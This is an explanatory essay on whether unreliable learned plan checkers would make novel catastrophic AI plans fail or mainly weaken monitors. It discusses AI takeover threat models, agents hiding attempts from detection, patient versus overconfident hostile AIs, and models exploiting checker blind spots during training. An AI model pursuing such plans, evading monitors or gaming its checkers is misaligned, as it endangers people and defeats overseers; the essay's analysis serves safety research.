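# Learned plan checkers: do they limit dangerous new AI plans, or mainly weaken safety oversight?

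## What is lost when a learned checker replaces an exact one?

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or moving a robot arm. Many agents write out a plan before they act, and checking it first is useful because one bad step can ruin a long plan. An agent can use an *exact checker*, a program that decides by fixed rules whether a plan, a proof or a piece of software is correct. It can also use a *learned checker*, a neural network, or a learned process inside one, that judges correctness from patterns acquired in training. Learned checkers make more mistakes, especially on problems unlike those in their training data. If the plan is dangerous, that weakness may keep the agent from carrying it out, or it may mainly hamper the systems that people use to catch the agent.

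Learned checkers are spreading because exact ones exist only where somebody has written down complete rules for what counts as correct, as in mathematics, programming and formal planning. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that formal methods do not directly carry over to most other areas where people use language models. A trained model is the obvious substitute there. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 checkers for robot behaviour, from human judges to neural networks. They found that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it comes, the weaker a high score is as evidence that the robot did its task.

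### An exact checker at work

Planning researchers write their problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the three parts of a PDDL problem. The *domain* lists the kinds of fact that can hold and the available actions, each with its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what it makes true or false). The *initial state* lists the facts that hold at the start, and the *goal* specifies what must hold at the end.

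The best-known exact checker for such plans is VAL. In *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, its developers, Howey and Long (2003), trace it to the third International Planning Competition, which gave the field an agreed meaning for PDDL2.1 and therefore the agreed definition of a valid plan that VAL implements.

Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, shows how it works. A hand moves blocks about on a table, one at a time. Suppose that block C sits on block A, that A and B stand on the table, and that the goal is to have A on B. An agent proposes three steps:

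1. Unstack C from A.
2. Pick up A.
3. Stack A on B.

VAL starts with a list of the initial facts: C is on A, A and B are on the table, nothing is on B or C, and the hand is empty. Step 1 requires that C be on A, that nothing be on C and that the hand be empty. These conditions hold, so VAL updates the list to show that the hand holds C and is no longer empty, and that nothing is on A. Step 2 requires that A be on the table with nothing on it and that the hand be empty. A meets its conditions, but the hand is still holding C, so VAL reports an unmet precondition at step 2 and the plan fails. Putting C down between the two steps would fix the plan. If every action had been executable, VAL would then have compared the final state with the goal, which is the second of the two tests that *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) describes.

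An exact checker treats a state *s* as a set of facts. An action can run in *s* only if its preconditions hold there, and the next state is (*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts. A plan is valid if each action can run in turn and the last state satisfies the goal. Validity does not depend on whether the plan looks sensible or whether anyone has seen one like it.

### Soundness, completeness and the model of the world

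A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong plan, and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong plans it accepts, which is zero for a sound checker.

Balcan and colleagues regard accepting a wrong step as worse than rejecting a right one, because a system builds on the wrong step but can ask for another attempt after a rejection. That is usually true, but wrong rejections can also do harm. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 solve graph-colouring puzzles (colour the points so that no two joined points match) and judge its own answers in a loop. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The share of puzzles solved fell from 16% with a single attempt to 2% with the loop, because the system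 kept discarding right answers and ended on worse ones.

VAL falls short of both properties, though only in unusual cases. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it could confuse two different facts, P(OA, OB) and P(O, AOB), which spell the same letters when run together, and they used this to build invalid plans that VAL accepts. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems. They built a new validator with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid by their stated definition. The proof does not cover the part of the program that reads the input files, so users must still trust that part.

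Programmers can fix these bugs, but even a bug-free checker shows only that a plan is valid under the rules in the domain file. Someone still has to make sure that the file describes the world correctly. If the file omitted "the hand must be empty" from the preconditions for picking up a block, VAL would correctly apply the remaining rules and pass the three-step plan above, even though the real hand would still be full. Wan and colleagues likewise point out that formal guarantees for robots hold only when the written criteria, the estimate of the current state and the assumptions about physics all match the task.

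### How checking moves into the weights

An agent can call an exact checker only if it has a formal description of its problem. Developers can instead use the checker during training, on problems that have one, and then run the model without it. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, using the checker VAL and a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) that had already been trained on example plans.

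For each problem the model wrote three candidate plans, with some randomness so that they differed. VAL checked each one, and the researchers converted its report into a score: +1 for a valid plan that reaches the goal, +0.1 for an executable plan that misses the goal, −0.1 for a plan that breaks a precondition, and 0 for most other failures, such as unreadable text. (An illegal plan thus scored slightly worse than gibberish.) The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each plan with its siblings. If *r* is a plan's score, μ the mean score in the group and σ the standard deviation, the plan's *advantage* is

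(*r* − μ) / σ

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Three plans scoring 1, 0.1 and −0.1 have a mean of about 0.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.48, so their advantages are roughly +1.39, −0.49 and −0.91. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the first plan more probable and the other two less so, and moves on to the next problem. In the test the model wrote a single plan, and VAL only graded it afterwards. On the kinds of problem used in training, the share of valid plans levelled off at around 80%; on two kinds left out of training, it was zero.

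This procedure trains the model on one score per plan, not on VAL's rules themselves. The model learns whatever regularities in the training problems go with high scores. Those may include the actual preconditions, or only surface features of plans that tend to pass. The score can also reward something other than what was intended. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, over an estimated 199,662 verifier calls. The reward rose quickly, but it gave partial credit to programs that built without passing verification, so a higher reward did not necessarily mean progress on the original tasks.

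A simpler method skips the scores and keeps only the plans that pass. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, let a model reason at length and try each Blocksworld problem up to eight times, collected 24 plans that VAL accepted, and trained the same model to produce such plans directly, without the long reasoning. On 80 new problems, with one attempt each, the number of valid plans rose from 1 to 57. Salas's follow-up gives reason to doubt that the model learned to judge plans as VAL does. Across eight repeated training runs, plans selected by VAL did not reliably produce a better planner than plans the model had selected itself. The comparison is weak, since 13 of the 24 problems had only one candidate plan to choose from and the work covers a single toy domain. Still, much of the gain may have come from training the model to do quickly what it could already do slowly, with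 little learned about checking plans.

### Better planners, self-judges and separate checkers

Training on a checker's verdicts can produce three different things, and only two of them are checkers.

It can produce a generator that writes valid plans more often. The models of Belcamino and colleagues and of Salas are of this kind, and they return a plan but no verdict, so they have a failure rate but no false acceptance rate. Such a model may test each step internally before writing it, or it may have learned only which steps usually come next. We can't tell which from its success rate on familiar problems.

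It can also produce a model that judges its own work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained language models on mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies earned reward for right answers. Others received a question together with an answer they had written, said whether it was correct, and earned reward when a rule-based checker agreed. The researchers then asked the models to judge solutions written by another model:

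| Model size (parameters) | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

In the two smaller models, training to solve problems barely improved judging or made it worse. In the largest, the two kinds of training had almost the same effect on judging, so the gap may not persist in larger models, but three small models are too few to tell. The copies trained to judge are a clear case of *internalized verification*, in which a model checks with its own weights after being trained on an outside checker's verdicts.

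The remaining possibility is a separate learned checker, a second network that reviews what the first one writes. Arora and Kambhampati (2023), in *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models*, built an early one for Blocksworld from GPT-2. They used actions from successful plans as correct examples and randomly chosen actions as incorrect ones, rather than an exact checker's verdicts. They assumed, reasonably, that a random action is seldom legal. When the checker was used to discard bad attempts, the share of test problems on which the system proposed a plan with an illegal action fell from 52.5% to 5%, though the researchers note that their checker can both accept illegal actions and reject legal ones. More recent designs are more elaborate. For example, *GNNVerifier* (2026) represents a plan as a graph and scores its individual steps,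 the links between them and the whole plan.

A learned checker can depend on the generator even when the two are separate networks. Arora and Kambhampati got their best results with a checker they made by training the generator further. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's own checking signal can have the same blind spots as the work it checks, but adds that internal checkers do not fail in every setting.

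### How far to trust an accepted plan

Suppose that a checker, of whatever kind, accepts a plan. The chance that the plan is good depends on three quantities: *b*, the share of candidate plans that are good; *t*, the share of good plans that the checker accepts; and *f*, its false acceptance rate. Good accepted plans make up *b·t* of all candidates and bad accepted plans (1 − *b*)·*f*, so the chance that an accepted plan is good is

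*b·t* / (*b·t* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

A familiar task might have *b* = 0.2, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05. Of 1,000 candidate plans, 200 are good, and the checker accepts 180 of them along with 40 of the 800 bad ones. About 82% of the accepted plans are therefore good (180 of 220). On an unfamiliar task, good plans might be rarer and the checker might accept a larger share of bad ones, with *b* = 0.01, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. Of 1,000 candidates, it then accepts 9 of the 10 good plans and 297 of the 990 bad ones, so only about 3% of the accepted plans are good (9 of 306). These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

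Both changes lower the figure, but the scarcity of good plans lowers it more. With *f* still at 0.05, the fall in *b* alone would bring it down to about 15%; with *b* still at 0.2, the rise in *f* alone would bring it to about 43%. The checker also approves more candidates on the unfamiliar task (31% against 22%), so a higher approval rate does not mean that more of the approved plans are good. For a sound exact checker, *f* is zero and the formula gives 100% whatever the value of *b*, provided that the description of the world is right. The main loss in switching to a learned checker is that a verdict no longer means the same on an unfamiliar problem as on a familiar one. Its reliability depends on how rare good plans are and on how the checker behaves on plans of that kind, and the user may know neither.

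The same formula can be applied to real figures. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 model with no special training for the job, judge 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 131 of the 155 correct plans and 64 of the 345 incorrect ones, so about 67% of the plans it accepted were correct. A checker does not always become more permissive on unfamiliar problems. In a version with disguised names, GPT-4 rejected nearly all plans, including correct ones. In the worst case, *t* equals *f*, so the formula returns *b* and the verdict carries no information. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that a language model used as a checker came close to this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

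### Two readings of the same weakness

On the reassuring reading, a dangerous new plan is likely to be an *unprecedented plan*, one whose crucial steps, or combination of steps, have no close match in the checker's training data. An agent that relies on a learned checker will then miss mistakes in the plan, and the plan will probably fail when the agent tries to carry it out.

On the worrying reading, the agent does not have to get the plan right in advance, because it can correct errors using *real-world feedback*, which is what it learns by carrying out part of the plan and observing the result. The *monitors* meant to stop it are systems that review an agent's actions or written reasoning and flag what looks harmful. These monitors are now often language models themselves, and they may grow unreliable on the same plans. The weakness would then hinder the overseers more than it hinders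 the agent.

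## Why might unreliable self-checking make dangerous new plans fail?

The reassuring reading rests on four premises, which together lead to a conclusion:

1. A plan that would cause a catastrophe has to be unprecedented.
2. Learned checkers are least reliable on unprecedented plans.
3. An agent with such a plan has to rely on its own learned checker, because no exact checker covers the plan.
4. The plan has to work at nearly the first attempt, because a visible failure would lead people to shut the agent down.
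5. Such a plan will therefore rarely succeed.

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. Its premises come from separate debates about planning, the pace of innovation and AI takeover.

### Where the premises come from

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University has made the fullest case that language models need outside checkers. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the group argued that a language model cannot plan by itself but can propose plans for a sound outside checker to test. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that nobody can write a sound checker for a task that depends on tacit knowledge, and that without one it is easier to mistake a language model for a competent critic. This matters for catastrophic plans because predicting how a government would react to a strange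 emergency depends on tacit knowledge.

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) pointed out that training on a checker's verdicts rewards correct final answers but does not guarantee correct reasoning before them. They reproduce a long planning trace in which DeepSeek R1, a model trained this way, writes that it will check each step's prerequisites and effects. They argue that such a passage is no evidence that the model actually checked the steps.

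This work supports the premise that an agent can't guarantee its own plans, but it doesn't show that a learned checker must be inaccurate. Newer models have also long since surpassed those described in the 2024 papers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, give a broader reason to expect trouble with anything new. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan writes that AI can no longer advance by learning from the internet and has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. According to an account of their view in *Prospect* magazine, an AI driver needs thousands of hours of experience with both ordinary traffic and uncommon events, such as a box falling off a lorry. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside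 the systems and would remain even if AI began to improve itself. An AI agent couldn't practise a takeover for thousands of hours, so on this view it would attempt one with very little relevant experience.

The comparison with cars has a weakness, because a car company needs a system that almost never fails over millions of journeys, while an attacker needs only one success and may accept poor odds. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disputes the general claim that there are strict "speed limits" on AI progress.

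Participants in online forums have argued that takeover scenarios often assume planning takes an AI little effort, but agents built on language models have been notably weak at planning over longer periods and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents capable of serious harm may therefore plan less than a human attacker would.

### How checking errors spoil a long plan

The longer a plan is, the more it depends on its checker. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the agent proposes a correct next step half the time. Without checking, the whole plan is right about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). With a perfect checker, the agent can retry each step until it passes, and will almost certainly produce a correct plan. Balcan and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a good enough learned checker turns a weak generator into a reliable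 one.

A checker that makes mistakes helps much less. If it accepts 90% of correct steps and 5% of incorrect ones, an accepted step is right about 95% of the time, and the whole plan is right about 34% of the time. If it accepts 30% of incorrect steps, an accepted step is right 75% of the time, and the whole plan is right only 0.3% of the time. These figures are illustrative and assume that the agent cannot repair a bad step by trying it and watching the result.

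Unreliable self-checking makes plans fail mainly through false acceptance, when the checker approves a bad step. A false rejection usually only makes the agent do some extra computation, but if the checker rejects the same good step every time, the agent can never use that step and may lose the only plan that would have worked.

Balcan and colleagues also show that a false rejection can lead to a false acceptance. In their example, a checker learns only from interactions that a perfect checker judged. When the learned checker mistakenly rejects a good step, the generator starts to propose a bad step that almost never came up in training, and the checker may well accept it.

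When Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's verdicts on its own answers with those of a sound checker, performance rose substantially in every domain they tried. The amount of explanation that came with the verdict often made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from having a reliable yes or no. An agent judging its own unprecedented plan has no source for such a verdict.

Unreliable self-checking could lead to fewer successful dangerous plans, and perhaps earlier detection, but it would not prevent all harm. A false rejection leads an agent to do nothing, while a false acceptance leads it to launch a plan that fails, and a failed attempt at a catastrophe can still kill people.

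### What happens when an agent picks the best-looking plan

Many agents produce a large number of candidate plans and carry out the one with the highest score. This makes checking errors more harmful, because the top plan may be a bad one that the checker overrated.

Suppose that an agent scores 100 plans and that

score = true quality + error

True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The error follows another bell curve with an average of 0 and variance σ², and it is unrelated to quality. The scores then have variance 1 + σ². The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.5 × √(1 + σ²). On average a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of any score reflects true quality, and the rest is error. Multiplying the two gives the expected true quality of the chosen plan:

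2.5 / √(1 + σ²)

The chosen plan's true value averages 2.2 with a fairly accurate checker (σ² = 0.25) and 1.1 with an inaccurate one (σ² = 4). With the inaccurate checker, the top score averages about 5.6, so the agent overestimates its chosen plan by about 4.5 standard deviations. Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

Even so, using the inaccurate checker is better than choosing at random, because a plan chosen with it is 1.1 standard deviations better than average. Whether that is enough depends on how good a plan must be to succeed. The table compares an easy goal, which any plan more than 1 standard deviation above average achieves, with a hard one that requires 3.

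| Checker | Average true quality of chosen plan | Chance of success, undemanding goal | Chance of success, demanding goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (σ² = 0) | 2.5 | nearly 100% | 13% |
| Fairly accurate (σ² = 0.25) | 2.2 | 99% | 10% |
| Inaccurate (σ² = 4) | 1.1 | 55% | 2% |
| None (random choice) | 0 | 16% | 0.1% |

The agent with an inaccurate checker still achieves the undemanding goal more often than not, but its chance of achieving the demanding goal falls to 2%, about a sixth of what a perfect checker would give. The argument therefore holds only if the checker is unreliable and catastrophe is a demanding goal, meaning one that only a tiny share of candidate plans would achieve. That seems likely for defeating all of humanity, and less likely for, say, disabling a hospital's computers.

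The agent could also make up for a poor checker by considering more plans. To reach an average quality of 2.2 with σ² = 4, it would have to score about two million plans instead of 100. A poor checker is therefore a modest obstacle if each plan takes almost no computation, but a serious one if each takes hours.

### When errors have heavy tails

If a checker's errors follow a bell curve, very large errors are extremely rare. But many real checkers have blind spots, patterns that earn a top score whatever the plan's quality. Their errors can therefore be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve allows. When errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, a longer search eventually stops helping, because nearly all the plans with the most extreme scores got those scores through error.

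Suppose that one plan in a hundred hits a blind spot in the fairly accurate checker above and gets the maximum score regardless of its quality. An agent that scores 10 plans will probably not encounter such a plan, and its choice has an average quality of about 1.2. With 100 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one hits the blind spot, and the average falls to 0.8. With 1,000 plans, the agent almost certainly picks a blind-spot plan, so it is more confident in its choice even though that choice is no better than a random one. More searching helps instead if true quality has the heavier tail, meaning that a few plans are so good that their quality outweighs any error.

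Experiments provide evidence of such blind spots. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied checkers that compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known right answer. Checkers that used fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones, often because the format was unexpected. The researchers therefore added a small language model to re-examine the rejected answers. A model trained with rewards from this combination averaged 57.3% on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 55.0% when the rewards came from the rules alone.

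The researchers then tried checkers trained specifically for the job. These did better on a fixed set of test answers, but some were easier to exploit. The model in training found patterns that the checker wrongly marked as correct, so it received rewards without solving the problems. With a checker the researchers had trained themselves, the model's best average was 55.6%, so a checker with higher measured accuracy had produced a worse model. In separate tests, strings as simple as empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every checker that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

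The task in this experiment was much easier than judging a plan, since the checkers had the right answer in front of them. The result suggests that an agent trained against its own learned checker may come to favour plans that exploit the checker's flaws, without having any way to notice. But checkers that gave a verdict directly, without written reasoning, were notably more robust, and Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation when they trained a model with one of them. All the checkers were small, and an attack that works on a model of 1.5 billion parameters may not work on a much larger one.

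### A lower bound for cases the checker has never seen

The experiments don't show whether a better training method could remove the errors. Balcan and colleagues give a mathematical reason to think that no training method could remove them in the worst case.

Their construction has *n* hard problems and one easy one. Each hard problem comes with an ambiguous step, which is wrong in a random share β of the hard problems and right in the rest. Nothing about the step shows whether it is right, so a checker can learn this only from an example of the same problem. The checker trains on *m* examples, and each hard problem has a 1 in 8*m* chance of appearing in any one example, so the training data contain on average at most an eighth of the hard problems.

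The checker must then decide what to do with ambiguous steps it has not seen. Let *q* be the share of them that it accepts. If it accepts a wrong one, the system gives a wrong answer. If it rejects a right one, the generator in this construction proposes only bad steps from then on, so the system must either accept one of those or eventually say "I don't know". The generator proposes the ambiguous step half the time. Whenever at least half of the right and half of the wrong steps are missing from the training data, the chance that a new problem ends in a wrong answer or in "I don't know" is on average at least

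(*n* / 32*m*) × [β*q* + (1 − β)(1 − *q*)]

If half of the ambiguous steps are wrong (β = ½), the bracket equals ½ for every value of *q*, so making the checker stricter or more lenient doesn't change the total. Only more examples reduce it, and doubling *m* halves it.

For a dangerous agent, a wrong answer corresponds to launching a plan that fails, and "I don't know" corresponds to doing nothing, so both outcomes fit the reassuring view that unreliable self-checking limits dangerous plans. But the construction makes unseen cases as hard as possible, because the right verdict on one problem gives no information about the right verdict on another. Real problems have more in common. Gravity, network protocols and bank transfers work the same way in an unprecedented plan as in an ordinary one, and a checker that has learned such regularities can apply them to plans it has never seen. Experiments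 are needed to find out how far learned checkers actually do this.

### Dangerous plans made of familiar steps

One objection to the first premise is that a plan can be new as a whole even if every step is familiar. In forum debates about takeover, writers list steps such as stealing money, breaking into computer systems, and hiring, bribing or threatening people. Criminals and governments have done all of these many times, and language models' training data contain many descriptions of them, so an agent might check each step quite well.

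Another example from Balcan and colleagues shows when this would be enough. In river-crossing puzzles, a farmer has to take several items across a river in a small boat without leaving the wrong ones together. A learned checker can keep a list of known legal moves and accept a solution only if every move is on the list, so it never accepts an illegal solution. It can wrongly reject a legal one, but each time it adds a legal move to its list, so it makes at most one mistake per legal move. Once the list is complete, the checker judges every solution correctly, including untried combinations of moves.

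This works because the legality of each move depends only on the position just before it. Balcan and colleagues similarly assume throughout that a step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it. Real-world plans often break this assumption. Ten ordinary bank transfers may together set off a fraud alert. A bribe that would have worked in a quiet week may fail once newspapers have reported a break-in. Scale matters too, since breaking into one company is familiar but breaking into ten thousand at once is not. A plan made entirely of familiar steps can therefore combine them in an unprecedented way, but the novelty may be confined to a few points where the steps affect one another. The agent could then concentrate its effort on those points, or choose a plan that has few of them.

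Some forum writers suggest that an AI would not need one grand plan, because it could pursue a thousand small ones at once. If each of 100 plans had a 2% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. In practice the outcomes would be far from independent. The same checker approved all the plans, so they are likely to share its mistakes, and the first failure that people notice could lead them to stop the others.

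The premise that a catastrophic plan must be new is also truer of some catastrophes than others. Nobody has ever disempowered humanity, so there is no proven method to copy. But people have attacked power grids and released poison before, so an agent aiming for harm on that scale could work from successful examples.

### Overconfident agents and patient ones

An agent that knows its checker is unreliable may wait rather than attempt a plan that is likely to fail. In the selection example, an agent that knew σ² was 4 would divide each score by 5 to estimate the plan's true quality. Its top plan, with a score of 5.6, would have an estimated quality of only about 1.1, so the agent would not act if the goal required 3.

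To make this correction, the agent has to know how large its checker's errors are on that kind of plan, and for unprecedented plans it has little evidence to estimate this from. One older result suggests that models can be bad at recognising when they have no good plan. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a study by Kambhampati's group, tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on planning problems, some of which had no solution. The model did not reliably notice when a problem was unsolvable, and in most such cases it still produced an incoherent plan. Newer models may well be better at this.

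The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that a few overconfident agents would be enough to alert the world. In his first simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need before they can probably defeat humanity. Their estimates average 10 years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Each AI attacks when its own estimated time has passed. The first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, because the AI with the most optimistic estimate moves first. In a second simulation, better AIs arrive one after another over five years, and later ones need less preparation and make smaller errors in their estimates. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack comes after 1.7 years and is 7.6 years too early.

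The result depends heavily on how many AIs make independent estimates. In the first simulation, each AI is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the time it needs, and the first attack comes late enough only if no AI underestimates. The chance of that is about 0.1% with 10 AIs, 12.5% with 3, and 50% with one. A thousand copies of one model would probably share the same errors and behave more like a single AI. An early attack also does not always fail, since an AI that needs 10 years might still win if it attacks after 8. titotal describes the simulations as illustrations and the whole essay as speculative.

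He also considers agents that wait until they are almost certain of victory. He replies that every dangerous agent would have to be this cautious, and that waiting is risky because people may discover the agent or switch it off, or a stronger rival may appear. An agent that valued success highly enough might attack with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Other forum writers add that continued training could change the agent's goals while it waits. However, one participant expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity to be fairly rational already, so reckless attempts would come mainly from systems too weak to matter.

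*Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, and that any disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much less intelligent system. titotal agrees that weaker systems would attack first. He expects a failed attack to frighten governments into stopping the development of stronger systems, while the supplement advises against waiting for a clear warning. His case depends both on how agents misjudge their plans and on how people respond to a failure. He acknowledges that a laughably bad attack might instead persuade people that there was nothing to fear.

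If an agent waits, it can use the time to become less dependent on its learned checker. It could run exact checkers on the software parts of its plan, and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* notes that a simulator can sometimes stand in for a sound checker. A simulator is only as reliable as its model of the world, so it would help more with predicting how machinery behaves than how governments react. An unreliable checker may therefore only postpone a patient agent's attempt, which gives people more time to find the agent but also gives it more time to prepare.

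## Do learned checkers fail on unfamiliar problems?

Balcan and colleagues' worst case doesn't show how well a learned checker works on real problems unlike those in its training data, and few experiments test this directly. Some related experiments test whether a model can write plans for new kinds of problem, which is a different skill, and others test judgement on problems that are hard but not new.

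### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

The starkest result comes from Belcamino and colleagues, who generated 4,000 planning problems in each of ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, such as loading ferries, parking cars and stacking blocks. A conventional planning program solved each problem and VAL confirmed the solution. The researchers then trained their small language model to reproduce the solutions, keeping back a fifth of the examples for validation. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, but for none of 500 problems from two other domains, Rover and Briefcase.

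The version rewarded by VAL also scored zero on the unfamiliar problems, although its reward did not favor copying the wording of a particular solution. It evidently learned something narrower than the rules.

Two further versions suggest how narrow the checker's ability is. In one, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with an arbitrary label such as a_0, using new labels for each problem. The average on familiar domains fell to 71.4%, and the score in a domain called Maintenance fell from 98% to zero. In the other, they removed the step numbers and brackets from the plans, which lowered the average to 72.2% and the Blocksworld score from 90% to 4%. Neither change alters the logic of a problem, but the label experiment is hard to interpret because it removed both the meaning of the names and their consistency across problems.

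When the researchers inspected the failed plans on Rover and Briefcase, they found correct syntax, suitable objects for each action, and relatively few violated preconditions. But the plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So some of what the model learned about legal actions may have carried over, while its ability to work towards a goal did not. If so, a learned check of single steps could transfer better than learned planning does. This is only weak evidence, because the researchers don't report how many violations they found.

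The experiment's main limit is that it tested whether the model could write plans, not whether it could judge them. It also covered few kinds of problem. If 500 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is very probably below 0.6%, but only for problems from the two domains tested, which are a tiny sample of those that exist. The researchers ran each version once, with one small model, and they suggest that ten training domains may be too few for general planning skill to emerge. They regard the zero success rate as strong evidence of a gap in their setting, but they don't extend that conclusion to all forms of training.

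### What training to judge adds

Chen and colleagues trained models to judge mathematical solutions, and the skill proved useful for more than judging finished answers. The researchers took 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions, and asked the models to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve. In another test, the smallest model wrote many answers to each question and chose among them by majority vote. When the model had been trained as a judge, adding its own verdicts to the vote improved the result on three of four tests. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more problem out of 30. For the untrained model, adding verdicts mostly made no difference, and on one test it lowered the score from 14.3% to 10.7%.

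These gains are limited evidence about new problems, because the model learned to judge only on problems that it could already solve some of the time. Before each round of training, the researchers discarded every question on which all of the model's answers were wrong, since such questions gave it little to learn from. An unprecedented problem is likely to be of the kind they discarded. The tests were also all in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold in planning.

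### Mistakes that resemble the checker's own

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, testing 37 models on nine sets of problems that range from Sudoku to social science. Each model solved problems and judged solutions written by itself, by other models in its family, and by models from other families.

They measured a checker's usefulness by its *verifier gain*:

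gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and a checker accepts 80% of the right answers. If the checker also accepts 20% of the wrong ones, about 73% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 33 percentage points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, about 47% are right, and the gain shrinks to 7 points. Lu and colleagues confirmed that the measure predicts what happens in practice when a model keeps answering until the checker approves.

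Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were more accurate at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. To test whether similarity was the cause, the researchers compared the written solutions of different models. Models tended to accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own, even across families.

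Training Qwen3 models to reason at length raised their problem-solving accuracy by 35.4 percentage points on average, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking. They became substantially better at judging answers from other model families.

Part of the explanation may be that these models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. Any mistake left in the final answer has already passed one check by the same model, so it is likely to pass another. A rising false acceptance rate on a model's own answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at checking, because the remaining mistakes are the hardest for it to detect.

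Either way, an agent with a dangerous plan would gain little from rechecking its own plan. It would do better to ask a model from another family, if it could do so without being detected.

Checking also helped most in logic and mathematics, where, for example, confirming a finished Sudoku takes far less work than solving one. It helped less with factual questions, because a model needs much the same knowledge to confirm an answer as to produce it. A plan that depends on how a government or a market will react is closer to a factual question than to a Sudoku. However, the nine problem sets were all standard tests with known answers, so none was unprecedented. The finding about resemblance concerns who wrote the answer, not how new the question was.

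### Open problems in mathematics

Open mathematical problems come closest to a fair test on unprecedented work. In principle, there is no complete solution for a model to have memorised, yet experts can still grade an answer. Many tests use the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public database of these problems and their status.

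Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a system based on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that the database listed as open. The system wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and its own learned verifier decided which ones to pass on to human experts. The verifier passed 212 answers, of which the experts could grade 200:

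| Experts' verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not a meaningful answer to the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the answers the system had approved were wrong. Of the 13 good ones, eight matched solutions already in the literature, and Feng and colleagues describe the other five as seemingly new. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because that figure mixes new solutions with rediscovered ones and depends on the database's "open" labels being correct.

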